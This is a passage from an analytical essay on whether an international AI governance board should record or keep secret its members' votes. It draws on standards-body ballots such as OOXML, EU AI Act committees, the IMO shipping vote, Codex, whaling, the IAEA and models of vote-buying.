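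Not recording how each member voted protects secrecy more reliably than withholding the record, because a court cannot order an institution to release a record that doesn't exist. In a true secret ballot, the board has only ballot papers without names. But when the members are government delegates, a ministry usually has a written instruction on file that shows how the government meant to vote.

An AI board that left names out of its records for fear of the courts would invite a criticism already made of the EU Council. Transparency International EU describes how the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened a maladministration case against the Council and warned that its way of working encouraged governments to blame Brussels. She objected, among other things, that the Council's working groups did not systematically record which governments had taken which positions.

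### The AI Act's committee and Board

These rules carry over to AI through two bodies of government representatives under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Neither body votes on whether a company may release a general-purpose model. Under Article 93, the Commission itself can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 98 of the AI Act sets up a comitology committee under Regulation 182/2011, which votes on the Commission's implementing measures using the examination procedure. One of these measures, which the Commission adopted in March 2025, set the rules for a panel of independent scientific experts. The Act as adopted also gave the committee a vote on whether to make an industry code of practice generally valid across the EU. These decisions are closer to setting standards than to ruling on one company's product, so any single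 developer should put less pressure on the committee than it would on a board that licensed models.

Under Article 65, the European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state, appointed for a three-year term that can be renewed once. One of these representatives chairs it. The Commission's AI Office attends without a vote and runs the secretariat. The Board gives non-binding advice and recommendations. In August 2025, for example, it joined the Commission in judging the code of practice for general-purpose models adequate.

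The two bodies differ in what they must publish. The committee's agendas, summary records and voting results go in the comitology register, with the results in the usual form without names. The Act leaves the Board's voting arrangements to its rules of procedure, which need the support of two-thirds of the members (18 of 27), and does not require publication of how each member voted. Board papers in the AI Office's files still fall under the access law, because the Office is part of the Commission. After the Pollinis ruling, the Commission would struggle to withhold a government's position on a settled question merely because the Board had promised confidentiality.

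Abstention could matter on the Article 98 committee as much as it did for glyphosate. If a draft AI measure concerns human health or safety, "no opinion" stops the Commission from adopting it at the first stage. The Commission can normally adopt other measures unless 14 states oppose them. A safety test for a model with dangerous biological knowledge plainly concerns human safety, but a reporting template may not, so lawyers may well argue over which rule applies. If the appeal committee also gave "no opinion", the Commission would make the decision for either kind of measure.

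## Boards with company influence: evidence from technical standards bodies

In technical standards bodies, countries cast the votes, but regulated companies sit on the national committees that decide how each country votes. Publishing the countries' votes therefore neither prevents a company from controlling them nor reveals that it has done so. The best-documented example is the two ballots on a Microsoft file format in 2007 and 2008.

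### How an ISO ballot works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. For computing, it works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a joint committee called JTC 1. In a ballot on a draft standard, each national body votes yes or no, or abstains. The body usually settles its position in a national committee of interested parties, many of whom work for companies. A company generally pays a fee to join the committee, and a multinational can join in every country where it has a branch.

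A company can control a board through national committees without holding a majority of the committee seats. Suppose each of the eleven governments on the example board takes its instructions from a national committee of eleven people, who decide by simple majority. A company that fills six seats on each of six committees controls the board with 36 of the 121 seats, or about 30%. The board's recorded votes would show six countries in agreement but would not name the company.

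### Office Open XML fails, then passes

Office Open XML is Microsoft's format for modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO standard, which mattered to governments choosing a format for public records. In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry association, submitted Office Open XML to JTC 1 under a fast-track procedure, with a one-month review and a five-month ballot.

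A draft had to pass two tests. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by JTC 1's "participating" members had to be yes, and no more than a quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies could be no. Abstentions did not count in either. ISO's announcement of September 2007, which Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) preserves, reports that the draft failed both. ISO (2008) then announced that it had passed both. ISO gave only percentages, but Effi (2008), a Finnish digital-rights group that opposed the format, published the counts behind them:

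| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members (yes–no–abstain) | 17–15–9 | 24–8–9 | |
| Yes, as a share of their votes cast | 53% | 75% | At least 66.7% |
| All national bodies (yes–no–abstain) | 51–18–18 | 61–10–16 | |
| No, as a share of all votes cast | 26% | 14% | At most 25% |

The first ballot came much closer to meeting the limit on no votes than to winning enough support among participating members. If one country had abstained instead of voting no, the noes would have been 17 of 68, exactly the permitted quarter. To win enough support among participating members, five of them would have had to switch from no to yes.

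### Countries that joined for the vote

A country could move from observer to participating member at any time, and eleven did so shortly before the 2007 ballot closed. Two of them, Malta and Côte d'Ivoire, upgraded in the last few days, according to *P Country Upgrades Continue*, by the standards lawyer Andy Updegrove. In *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*, he found that nine of the eleven voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. His firm represented the consortium behind OpenDocument, so he was not neutral, but anyone can check his count against the record.

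Without those eleven newcomers, the participating members would have voted 8 to 14, or 36% in favour instead of 53%. Seven of the nine newcomers that voted yes then failed to vote in a later ballot on another document standard, which Updegrove took as a sign that they had joined for one purpose. In a comment on the post, the XML specialist Rick Jelliffe, whose company had done work for Microsoft, replied that many earlier arrivals were just as inactive. By his count, 11 of 21 countries that had joined since mid-2006 had never voted on any other draft, and those 11 countries had split evenly on Microsoft's format. Both men can be right, because the format attracted single-issue members on each side and the last to join leaned heavily towards yes.

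### The Swedish vote

The same thing happened on a smaller scale inside Sweden's national body. Any company that paid an entrance fee of about $2,500 could vote immediately. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reported that 23 new members had joined as late as the day before the meeting. Members backed the format by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). If all 23 new members voted yes, the existing members opposed the format by 6 votes to 2.

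Many of the newcomers had business links to Microsoft. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that the company had offered "market assistance" to firms that pledged their votes. Microsoft said that one employee had overstepped by e-mailing two partner companies.

The Swedish institute annulled the vote within days, but only because one participant had voted more than once (The Register, *SIS nixes OOXML approval*, 2007). Packing the room had broken no rule. There was no time to vote again before ISO's deadline, so Sweden abstained. The format would have failed that ballot even with a Swedish yes, since 18 of the 70 votes, or 25.7%, would still have been noes.

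Sweden's institute later changed its rules so that members must take part in the work before they can vote. This fixed the problem better than any disclosure rule would have. Reporters had already identified the new companies and their links to Microsoft within two days of the meeting, but the result would probably have stood if not for the double vote.

### The countries that changed their minds

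The national bodies had attached about 3,500 comments to their first votes, many of them duplicates, which left just over 1,000 separate issues. At a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, delegates had time to discuss about a fifth of the proposed changes and settled the rest by paper ballot. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes.

The eleven late upgrades were no longer decisive in 2008. According to Effi's list, two of them (Ecuador and Venezuela) were among the eight participating members that voted no. Even if the other nine all voted yes, the remaining members favoured the format by at least 15 to 6, or 71%, which was enough to approve it.

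The result depended on seven participating members that changed their votes from no to yes: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. If three of them had still voted no, the count would have been 21 to 11, or 65.6%, and the format would have failed.

ISO says the revisions had answered these countries' objections, while opponents blamed lobbying. The ballot results cannot show which explanation is right, because a country would have voted yes whether it was persuaded or pressured. The named record of the first ballot may have made pressure easier by giving lobbyists a list of the fifteen participating members whose votes they needed to change.

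Norway is the clearest case of a published vote that does not show who decided it. Most members of the Norwegian committee wanted to keep the country's no vote on Open XML, but the national body's administration changed it to a yes. eWeek's *Questions Swirl Around Open XML Approval* reports that the committee's chairman then asked ISO to suspend the vote pending an investigation. The published ballot showed only that Norway approved. Opponents of the format had also been recruiting, and Norway's committee had grown from six or seven members to about thirty, many from the open-source movement. IBM and Sun, which competed with Microsoft, campaigned against the format elsewhere.

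Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The appeals needed support from two-thirds of the members of ISO's and IEC's management boards to proceed, and none got it, according to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). ISO published the format as a standard that November.

### What the named votes were good for

Outsiders could test for improper influence only because each vote was attributed to a country. Effi compared the votes with an index of perceived corruption and found that countries with worse scores were more likely to vote yes in 2007. The link was gone in 2008. The test is crude, because these countries also tend to be poorer and may have fewer engineers to review a document of some 6,000 pages.

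The United States published more about its voting than most countries. A committee of companies and public agencies set the US position. It voted 12 to 3 with one abstention in 2007, and each company's vote became public. A Microsoft employee wrote in *Final US OOXML Voting Result* that the companies' positions were "really not surprising". NIST (2008), the federal standards agency and a member of the committee, reported the second vote as 11 to 4, with one abstention and one member not voting.

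Because the American vote was open to inspection at the level where companies took part, readers could judge how much weight to give the American yes. Disclosure did not stop Microsoft and its competitors from voting on Microsoft's format.

### Deciding without counting votes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, deals with packed meetings by not counting votes. It has no formal membership and so no list of eligible voters, and a company could send as many employees as it liked. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Pete Resnick, RFC 7282, 2014) sets out the alternative to voting.

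The chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus", which the group reaches when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accepted every one. The chair may ask people in the room to hum for or against an option, but Resnick treats the hum as a way to start a discussion and learn what the objections are. If a hundred people favour an option and five oppose it, the group may not have rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. The group may have rough consensus with only five in favour if the hundred people against have merely turned up to repeat an objection it has already considered.

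Under this method, the 23 Swedish companies would have gained no influence by attending unless they had also offered an argument. The IETF's mailing lists are also public, so anyone can see who argued what. A participant who thinks the chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal.

The method moves power from the voters to the chair, who usually also works for a company. It favours people whose employers pay them to keep arguing, and it is slow when money is at stake. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked a slowdown in the IETF's output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts of interest that came with the commercialisation of the internet.

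An AI board could use rough consensus to write a testing standard, because members can revise the text until they have addressed the objections. Rough consensus would be a poor way to decide whether to halt a particular model. The board cannot revise the model itself, and the developer could keep raising objections while the model stayed on sale.

### Named dissents on the accounting board

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules by which companies in more than 140 jurisdictions report their profits, so those companies have obvious reasons to lobby it. Its full-time members must give up their other jobs, and the board debates in public. When it has fourteen members, nine must approve a standard. The board names members who vote against a standard and prints their reasons with its own explanation of the standard. In 2016, thirteen members voted for new rules on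 leases, and Wei-Guo Zhang published a dissent.

Despite this openness, the board gave in to pressure from European governments in October 2008. During the banking crisis, they pushed it to let banks reclassify some assets and stop reporting falls in their market value as losses. The board changed the rule within days, without its normal public consultation, and let banks backdate the change to July. James Leisenring and John Smith dissented by name, so readers could see that the board was divided.

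The board has also resisted pressure from companies. Begoña Giner and Miguel Arce (2012) studied the letters it received about a rule requiring companies to treat employee share options as an expense. Companies and their consultants largely opposed the rule, but the board adopted it anyway. The letters don't show what lobbyists said in private, however.

Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna (2013) instead looked for influence in the careers of members of the IASB's American counterpart, which also names dissenters. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that relied on market values, which are more relevant to investors but less reliable. This is not necessarily evidence of capture, since people from finance may sincerely prefer market values. Allen and Ramanna could not have found this pattern from a list of votes alone, because they also needed to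 know the members' former employers.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union relies on two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the official standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The two organisations are writing them in a joint committee called JTC 21. The committee does not decide on the general-purpose models that an AI board would rule on, but many of the same companies take part.

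Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who sits on it. CEN and CENELEC publish no list, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The group searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part. In *Bias baked in* (2025), it gives this breakdown:

| Represented | People | Share |
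|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Four of them worked for Microsoft, four for IBM and four for Huawei. The sample is incomplete and may exaggerate the corporate share, because consultants and company staff have more reason than civil servants to advertise such work on LinkedIn. The European Commission, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were 200 and everyone missing from the sample came from outside industry, companies and consultancies would still account for 39% of the experts. The Commission also conceded that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts contributors at over 1,000,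 including those in national bodies, so the committee has grown or the two sources count it differently.

National delegations hold the votes, so they matter more than the individuals in the room. The trade unions and consumer groups that the EU pays to take part cannot vote. According to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025), CEN and CENELEC weight each country's vote by population, so a company gains most from influence in a few large countries. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the national AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must follow the position agreed at home but also helps to shape it.

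One expert described to the group a meeting at which people from seven countries raised their hands and voiced much the same opinion. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that all seven had the same line manager. Speakers at these meetings give only their name and country, and consultants need not declare who pays them. This is a single anonymous account, although a former consumer-group representative described similar scenes on the record. The expert's account also shows how consensus can go wrong when a chair is swayed by the number of hands, which is the mistake Resnick warns against.

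### Influence before anyone votes

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, is the international counterpart of JTC 21. Little about its membership is public. In early 2025 its chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and the leaders of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described it as almost entirely a forum for large technology companies.

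SC 42 matters in Europe because JTC 21 starts many of its drafts from international texts. A Microsoft employee edited the international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, and also became JTC 21's editor for the subject. Companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt that standard for the AI Act. The Commission objected that the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute delayed the work for more than a year, and JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the text line by line. A voting record would not have shown this influence, because it came from writing the first draft.

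In October 2025, with the standards running late, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European trade union confederation ETUC helps to produce, reports that the same package lets CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without the final vote if an earlier vote, at the public consultation stage, is positive. National bodies then have no chance to reject changes made after the consultation. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key participants opposed the plan. Whether a smaller group is easier or harder to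 watch depends on whether its members' employers are public.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and release the minutes and working documents. It did not ask for disclosure of how countries voted.

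Minutes and a list of participants exist, but only participants can read them. The European Commission cited data protection and copyright, and suggested that anyone interested could join a national body. In January 2025 it said that it had access to the list of members. That August it answered a formal request by saying that it held no documents indicating the experts' affiliations, which it confirmed in its reply to the Ombudsman. Both statements could be true if the list gives each expert's national body but not their employer. In that case, even an official with full access would see that the experts represented seven countries but not that they shared a line manager, as the anonymous expert had seen, unless their e-mail addresses revealed their employer.

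In April 2026 the Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2026) was still asking whether the public interest might require disclosure of agendas, minutes and participants' names. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). The finding covers the Commission's conduct, not whether companies dominate JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit.

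### Names, employers, money and contacts

An AI board could publish four kinds of information about a vote besides the countries' positions. The Swedish meeting and the meeting with seven raised hands give an idea of what each would reveal:

| Disclosure | Sweden, 2007 | Seven countries, one line manager |
|---|---|---|
| Country's vote | An abstention | Seven countries in agreement |
| Voters' names | A list of mostly unfamiliar participants | Seven unrelated people |
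| Employers | Many Microsoft partners among the newcomers | One company speaking seven times |
| Funding | Any marketing support promised for a vote | The clients behind any consultants |
| Contacts before the vote | The e-mail to partner companies | Any instructions from the line manager |

Employers are the most useful of the four, because they are easy to check and show connections between voters from different countries. Names are needed mainly so that others can verify the employers. Funding matters most for consultants and academics, because knowing their employer may reveal little about who pays for their time.

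Records of contacts before the vote are the closest thing to direct evidence of influence, but they are the hardest to verify because anyone with something to hide can leave out a meeting. Before considering a company's model, a board could also require the company to list all its contacts with members and national committees. The board could then compare the lists and question whoever had left out a meeting that the other side reported.

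These disclosures have to cover whoever decides the vote. If a government instructs its delegate on the advice of a national committee, publishing the delegate's employer will name only a ministry, when the board needs to know about the committee. In Sweden, the information came out two days after the vote. It has to be available before the vote, and committee membership has to be closed by then.

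Publishing members' employers will keep some experts away, and naming conflicts of interest can give biased members the excuse that Lukyanov and Salakhov describe. A national committee that objects to naming individuals could still publish its vote by employer, as the American committee did, without releasing any personal data.

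## Votes that can be bought or punished

In the file-format ballots, companies worked through national committees. A company or a state can also approach a board's members directly and offer them something for their votes, or threaten them. Either way, it needs to find out afterwards how they voted, and whether it can depends on the disclosure rule.

### Eleven votes for $1,100

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó proved in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that outsiders can buy a committee's decision for almost nothing if they can reward decisive votes differently from the rest.

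Suppose a developer wants the example board to approve a dangerous model. All eleven members are against it, and for each of them an approval would be as bad as losing $1 million. The developer privately promises each member $100 for a yes vote, plus another $1 million if that vote proves pivotal. Each member then faces these results:

| Yes votes among the other ten | If the member votes no | If the member votes yes |
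|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer (refused either way) | $0 | $100 |
| Exactly five (this vote decides) | $0 | $100 (loses $1,000,000, receives $1,000,100) |
| Six or more (approved either way) | −$1,000,000 | −$999,900 |

Each member is $100 better off voting yes in every row, so all eleven vote yes. No single vote changes the outcome, and the developer pays $1,100 for a decision that costs the members $11 million in total. An official deciding alone would have demanded $1 million.

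The developer has to make the large promise believable, because if exactly six members voted yes, it would owe them just over $6 million. It does not have to worry about the members talking to one another, because each would still gain $100 by breaking an agreement to vote no. According to the 2004 version of *Bribing Voters*, the members would need binding contracts or repeated dealings to sustain such an agreement.

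The vote count would not reveal the bribery either. The developer could make the offer to only seven members and win seven to four for $700, because no single vote is pivotal when seven members vote yes.

A unanimity rule defeats the scheme because approval then requires every member's vote, so the developer must pay all eleven in full. But it lets a rival company block a good model by buying one member's vote.

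### What the buyer loses under a secret ballot

Both parts of the offer require the developer to see individual votes. In a true secret ballot, it cannot tell who has earned the $100 or whether anyone was pivotal, so a member can accept the offer and still vote no.

Even with a secret ballot, the developer can see whether the board approved the model and can make payment depend on that. It would promise six members just over $1 million each if the board approves. Those six would then want approval and vote yes, at a total cost of just over $6 million. Secrecy makes the bribe more than five thousand times as expensive, but a company that expects to earn billions from the model might still pay it.

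Publishing the count makes votes easier to buy. Suppose the developer offers every member $100 if the vote is eleven to nil. A member who expects the other ten to vote yes might as well join them, because a lone no would not stop the model. This scheme is much less reliable than the first, since a member who expects the others to vote no has no reason to vote yes. Dal Bó adds that such offers work only if everyone knows about them, which is awkward for a briber. Even so, a board that mainly fears bribery should publish the outcome without the count.

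A show of hands that is not recorded by name can be the worst choice, because a buyer needs only one informant in the room to learn every vote, while the members' own governments and publics learn none. Dal Bó notes that publishing the votes would be better in that case, because the public would know as much as the buyer.

Dal Bó's model has only payments, but threats work the same way. A powerful state could warn each member that a no vote will cost it $100 and a pivotal no vote another $1 million. Voting yes is again $100 better in every case. If everyone complies, the state punishes nobody, so it spends nothing and leaves no payment to trace. Under a secret ballot, the state could only threaten to punish all eleven countries if the decision went against it, including those that had voted its way.

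### The shipping vote of October 2025

One example is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft "net-zero framework" that would charge ships for emissions above set limits. The vote was 63 to 16, according to *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025). Formal adoption, which the committee planned for October, required a two-thirds majority.

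A week before the vote, three US cabinet members announced that the government was considering retaliation against countries that supported the plan. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that the options included closing US ports to those countries' ships, restricting visas and imposing sanctions on officials.

Nine diplomats who spoke anonymously to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, described much more personal threats. They said American officials had told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be able to go ashore in US ports, and had told Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. European officials gave a similar account to Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues (2025), in *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, and mentioned threats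 to the visas of negotiators' relatives. The US government denied threatening or intimidating anyone personally but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal.

On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia immediately moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion came first, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. The committee voted on the adjournment by roll call. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* gives the result as 57 for, 49 against and 21 abstentions. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that eight countries did not attend.

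If five of the 57 states that voted for delay had voted against it, the motion would have failed. Opponents could have blocked the framework with fewer votes by letting the vote on adoption go ahead. If the same 106 states had voted yes or no on adoption, 36 noes would have denied it a two-thirds majority. A motion to delay was probably easier to support, because a government that had backed the rules in April could vote for it without openly reversing itself. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) confirms that some April supporters voted for delay.

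The pressure probably decided the vote, though it is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries, four times as many as it would have taken to reverse the result. Herbert Engineering lists the Bahamas, Liberia, Panama and the Philippines among the former supporters that backed the delay or abstained. The first three register a large share of the world's ships and the fourth supplies many of its sailors, so a ban from American ports would hurt them badly. But some delegations said they worried that the guidelines for applying the rules were unfinished, and Herbert Engineering concludes that the effect of geopolitics is unknown.

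A secret ballot would have given these governments some protection, because they could have assured Washington of their support and then voted against the adjournment. It would not have protected the officials who drafted the framework or argued for it in the room, and the United States had threatened sanctions on "officials sponsoring" such policies. Island states also could not have seen which of their allies had stopped supporting them.

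Such pressure is also unusual at the IMO, whose secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told AFP that he had never experienced that kind of meeting in 28 years. Recorded votes can work for decades and then fail the first time a powerful state exploits them.

### A vote that never came back

The IMO still uses roll calls, and its *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) explains that the committee's rules require it to list every member's vote. In spring 2026 the committee took a roll call on a resolution condemning Iran for attacks on shipping around the Strait of Hormuz. The resolution passed by 59 to 3, with 32 states abstaining and 38 absent, so more states avoided taking a side (70) than voted for or against (62). Iran itself had asked for the roll call, which shows that an accused state can use a recorded vote to make its accusers identify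 themselves.

Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the shipping framework remained largely intact after another round of talks in September 2026, despite American pressure. The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December and vote on adoption. On 30 November the IMO assigned that day to the regular committee instead (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)).

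The committee then approved an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the framework. Talks on it begin in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. Dominguez told reporters that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could have made the rules harder to apply later.

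He may be right about that. But no state has ever had to vote for or against adopting the framework, so a voter in the Philippines or Greece knows only that their government supported or tolerated a delay.

### Two close ballots on food

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards for the UN's food and health agencies, has settled two bitter disputes by secret ballot. In 1995 it adopted limits for growth hormone residues in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. In 2012 it adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 to 67, again with 7 abstentions.

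The United States wanted both standards and the European Union opposed them. Many of the other voters sold food to both of them, and a recorded vote would have forced those voters to offend one large customer or the other. Because the ballot was secret, neither customer could tell which voters to punish for opposing it.

Secret voting made governments less accountable, which was a serious loss because the votes had legal consequences. Under World Trade Organization rules that took effect in 1995, a country that bans a product within Codex limits may have to justify the ban scientifically. The United States used the hormone limits in its case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. The EU pointed out how narrowly the limits had passed, but in 1997 the WTO panel held that the size of the majority did not matter. Critics complained that governments had helped set the rules for everyone's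 food without having to tell their own citizens how they had voted.

In the ractopamine ballot, one changed vote would have produced a tie, so each of the 69 governments in favour was pivotal. Because the ballot was secret, outsiders cannot test those votes for improper influence the way Effi tested the file-format votes. The secrecy also did not make the losers more willing to accept the result, and the EU, China and Russia kept their restrictions on ractopamine.

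### Aid and whaling

The International Whaling Commission votes on most questions by show of hands or roll call. Japan, which wanted to resume commercial whaling, tried several times to change this to a secret ballot. It lost by 30 votes to 27 in 2005 and by 33 to 30 in 2006.

Japan and its allies wanted secret votes on whaling. They argued that small island states were afraid to support whaling openly because campaigners threatened them with tourist boycotts. Opponents argued that Japan was buying those states' votes with development aid, and that secrecy would hide this.

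Statistical studies by Andrew Miller and Nives Dolšak (2007), Jonathan Strand and John Tuman (2012), and Christian Dippel (2015) all found links between Japanese aid and votes for Japan's side. These links do not prove that Japan bought votes, since it may give more aid to countries that already agree with it. In 2010 undercover reporters from the Sunday Times filmed officials from several member states discussing what they would accept for their votes. Japan denied buying votes.

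Dal Bó's theory implies that a state buying votes should want to see them, so Japan's request for secrecy looks like evidence that it wasn't buying any. However, a donor with a long relationship can pay for other things it can see, such as joining the commission, attending and speaking on the donor's side. If a government has done all that in public, the donor may be fairly confident of its vote. Secrecy would then spare the recipient embarrassment without much harm to the donor.

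In 2011 the commission began requiring members to pay their fees by bank transfer from a government account, which made it harder for another state to pay on their behalf. A rule like this works whether votes are secret or recorded.

### Findings of breach at the atomic energy agency

The closest model for an AI board that decides whether states have broken the rules is the 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency inspects nuclear sites, and the board decides whether a country has met its obligations. Forethought notes that the board decides most matters by simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to choose the agency's director general.

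On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, its first such finding against Iran in almost 20 years. Nineteen members voted in favour. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. In November a board with partly different members voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand more information about Iran's enriched uranium. Both times the press could soon name the countries on each side.

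The members who voted yes in June took a visible risk, and those who abstained may have wanted to avoid it. Iran directed its response mainly at the agency. Iran announced a new enrichment site and, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities, suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The vote does not show whether Iran also pressured individual members beforehand.

Named votes are useful here because a finding of breach can lead to sanctions or be used to justify a war, and other states will want to know who supported it. If nineteen unnamed members had condemned Iran, Iran could have said that Washington had bought them, and nobody could have checked who they were. The names also show how limited the support was, because 19 is 86% of the votes cast but only 54% of the board.

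The same board chooses its director general by secret ballot. In 2009 Yukiya Amano won with 23 votes to 11 and one abstention. He needed two-thirds of the 34 votes cast, which is 22.7, so he had just enough. If the abstaining member had voted against him, he would have needed 24. The ballot did not show which government had abstained, which suits an official who must then inspect supporters and opponents alike. An AI board would have the same reason to appoint its inspectors by secret ballot, even if it recorded votes on findings of breach by name.

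### Gifts in secret elections

Elections at the United Nations are the main evidence against relying on secrecy. The General Assembly has elected countries to the Security Council and other bodies by secret ballot since 1947, and candidates still spend heavily on the voters. Before the 2020 Security Council election, Ireland took ambassadors to a U2 concert and Canada took them to see Céline Dion. Ireland won with 128 votes, exactly the number it needed, and Canada lost with 108, though nobody knows how much the concerts affected the result.

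Older stories of vote-buying are cruder, and not all of them involve secret ballots. In *When UN Elections Were Once Tainted by Trade-Offs, Cheque Book Diplomacy*, Deen (2026) repeats rumours that an oil-rich state once gave diplomats Swiss watches, which were then visible on the hands raised for its candidate. Because the vote was open, the state could see who had voted as it wanted. Deen also describes a European country that offered Mediterranean cruises in return for votes, and an Asian donor that paid for a project in the Maldives and asked for the country's vote whenever no Maldivian interest was at stake.

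Governments also trade votes, promising support in one election for support in another. Secrecy makes these promises hard to enforce. After Australia lost a Security Council election in 1996 despite the pledges it had collected, its ambassador, Richard Butler, blamed "rotten lying bastards". Governments still trade votes, presumably because most of them keep most of their promises and asking for a pledge takes little effort.

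A buyer may also persuade voters that the ballot isn't secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that an offer to buy a vote can itself have this effect in national elections, since voters may assume that nobody would pay for a vote without a way to check it. A delegate who suspects a hidden camera or a leak by a clerk will behave much as if the vote were public.

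More money seems to go to buying public votes than secret ones. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% when the country takes a temporary seat on the Security Council, where members vote in public. Part of that increase may pay for influence other than votes.

Secrecy also keeps a government's vote from its own citizens. In 2017 UN members elected Saudi Arabia to a commission on women's rights. An Irish minister refused to tell the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, how the country had voted, and said disclosure could damage relations between states and would probably put smaller ones at a serious disadvantage. Belgium's prime minister, Charles Michel, admitted that his country had voted for Saudi Arabia and said he regretted it. The Irish argument is reasonable as a defence against foreign pressure, but secrecy also protects a government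 that made an embarrassing choice.

### What a corrupt delegate would charge

The $6 million price under a secret ballot is based on the assumption that each member personally minds a bad decision as much as losing $1 million. A civil servant on a three-year posting may mind much less and worry mainly about being sacked for disobeying instructions. A secret ballot removes that worry, because the ministry cannot see that its delegate has sold the vote.

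Dal Bó's model can handle this by adding a personal cost for casting the wrong vote in public. The buyer of a recorded vote then has two options. It can use the pivotal trick on seven members and cover only their personal cost, or it can fully compensate six members for both losses. (Dal Bó's formula for larger committees has the buyer pay every member, but his earlier result shows that seven are enough here.) Under secrecy, the buyer pays six members for the bad decision alone. These are the cheapest prices on the example board:

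| Loss to each member from a bad decision | Loss from being seen to vote wrongly | Price, recorded vote | Price, secret ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $700 | $6,000,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 | $6,000,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $6,060,000 | $60,000 |

In the last row, secrecy makes the board about a hundred times cheaper to buy. By this calculation, a recorded vote is safer when the loss from being seen to vote wrongly exceeds six-sevenths of the loss from the bad decision. Dal Bó's analysis is more favorable to secrecy because he assumes that the public would replace the whole committee after a bad decision. Eleven governments are unlikely to do that together, so the table omits this assumption.

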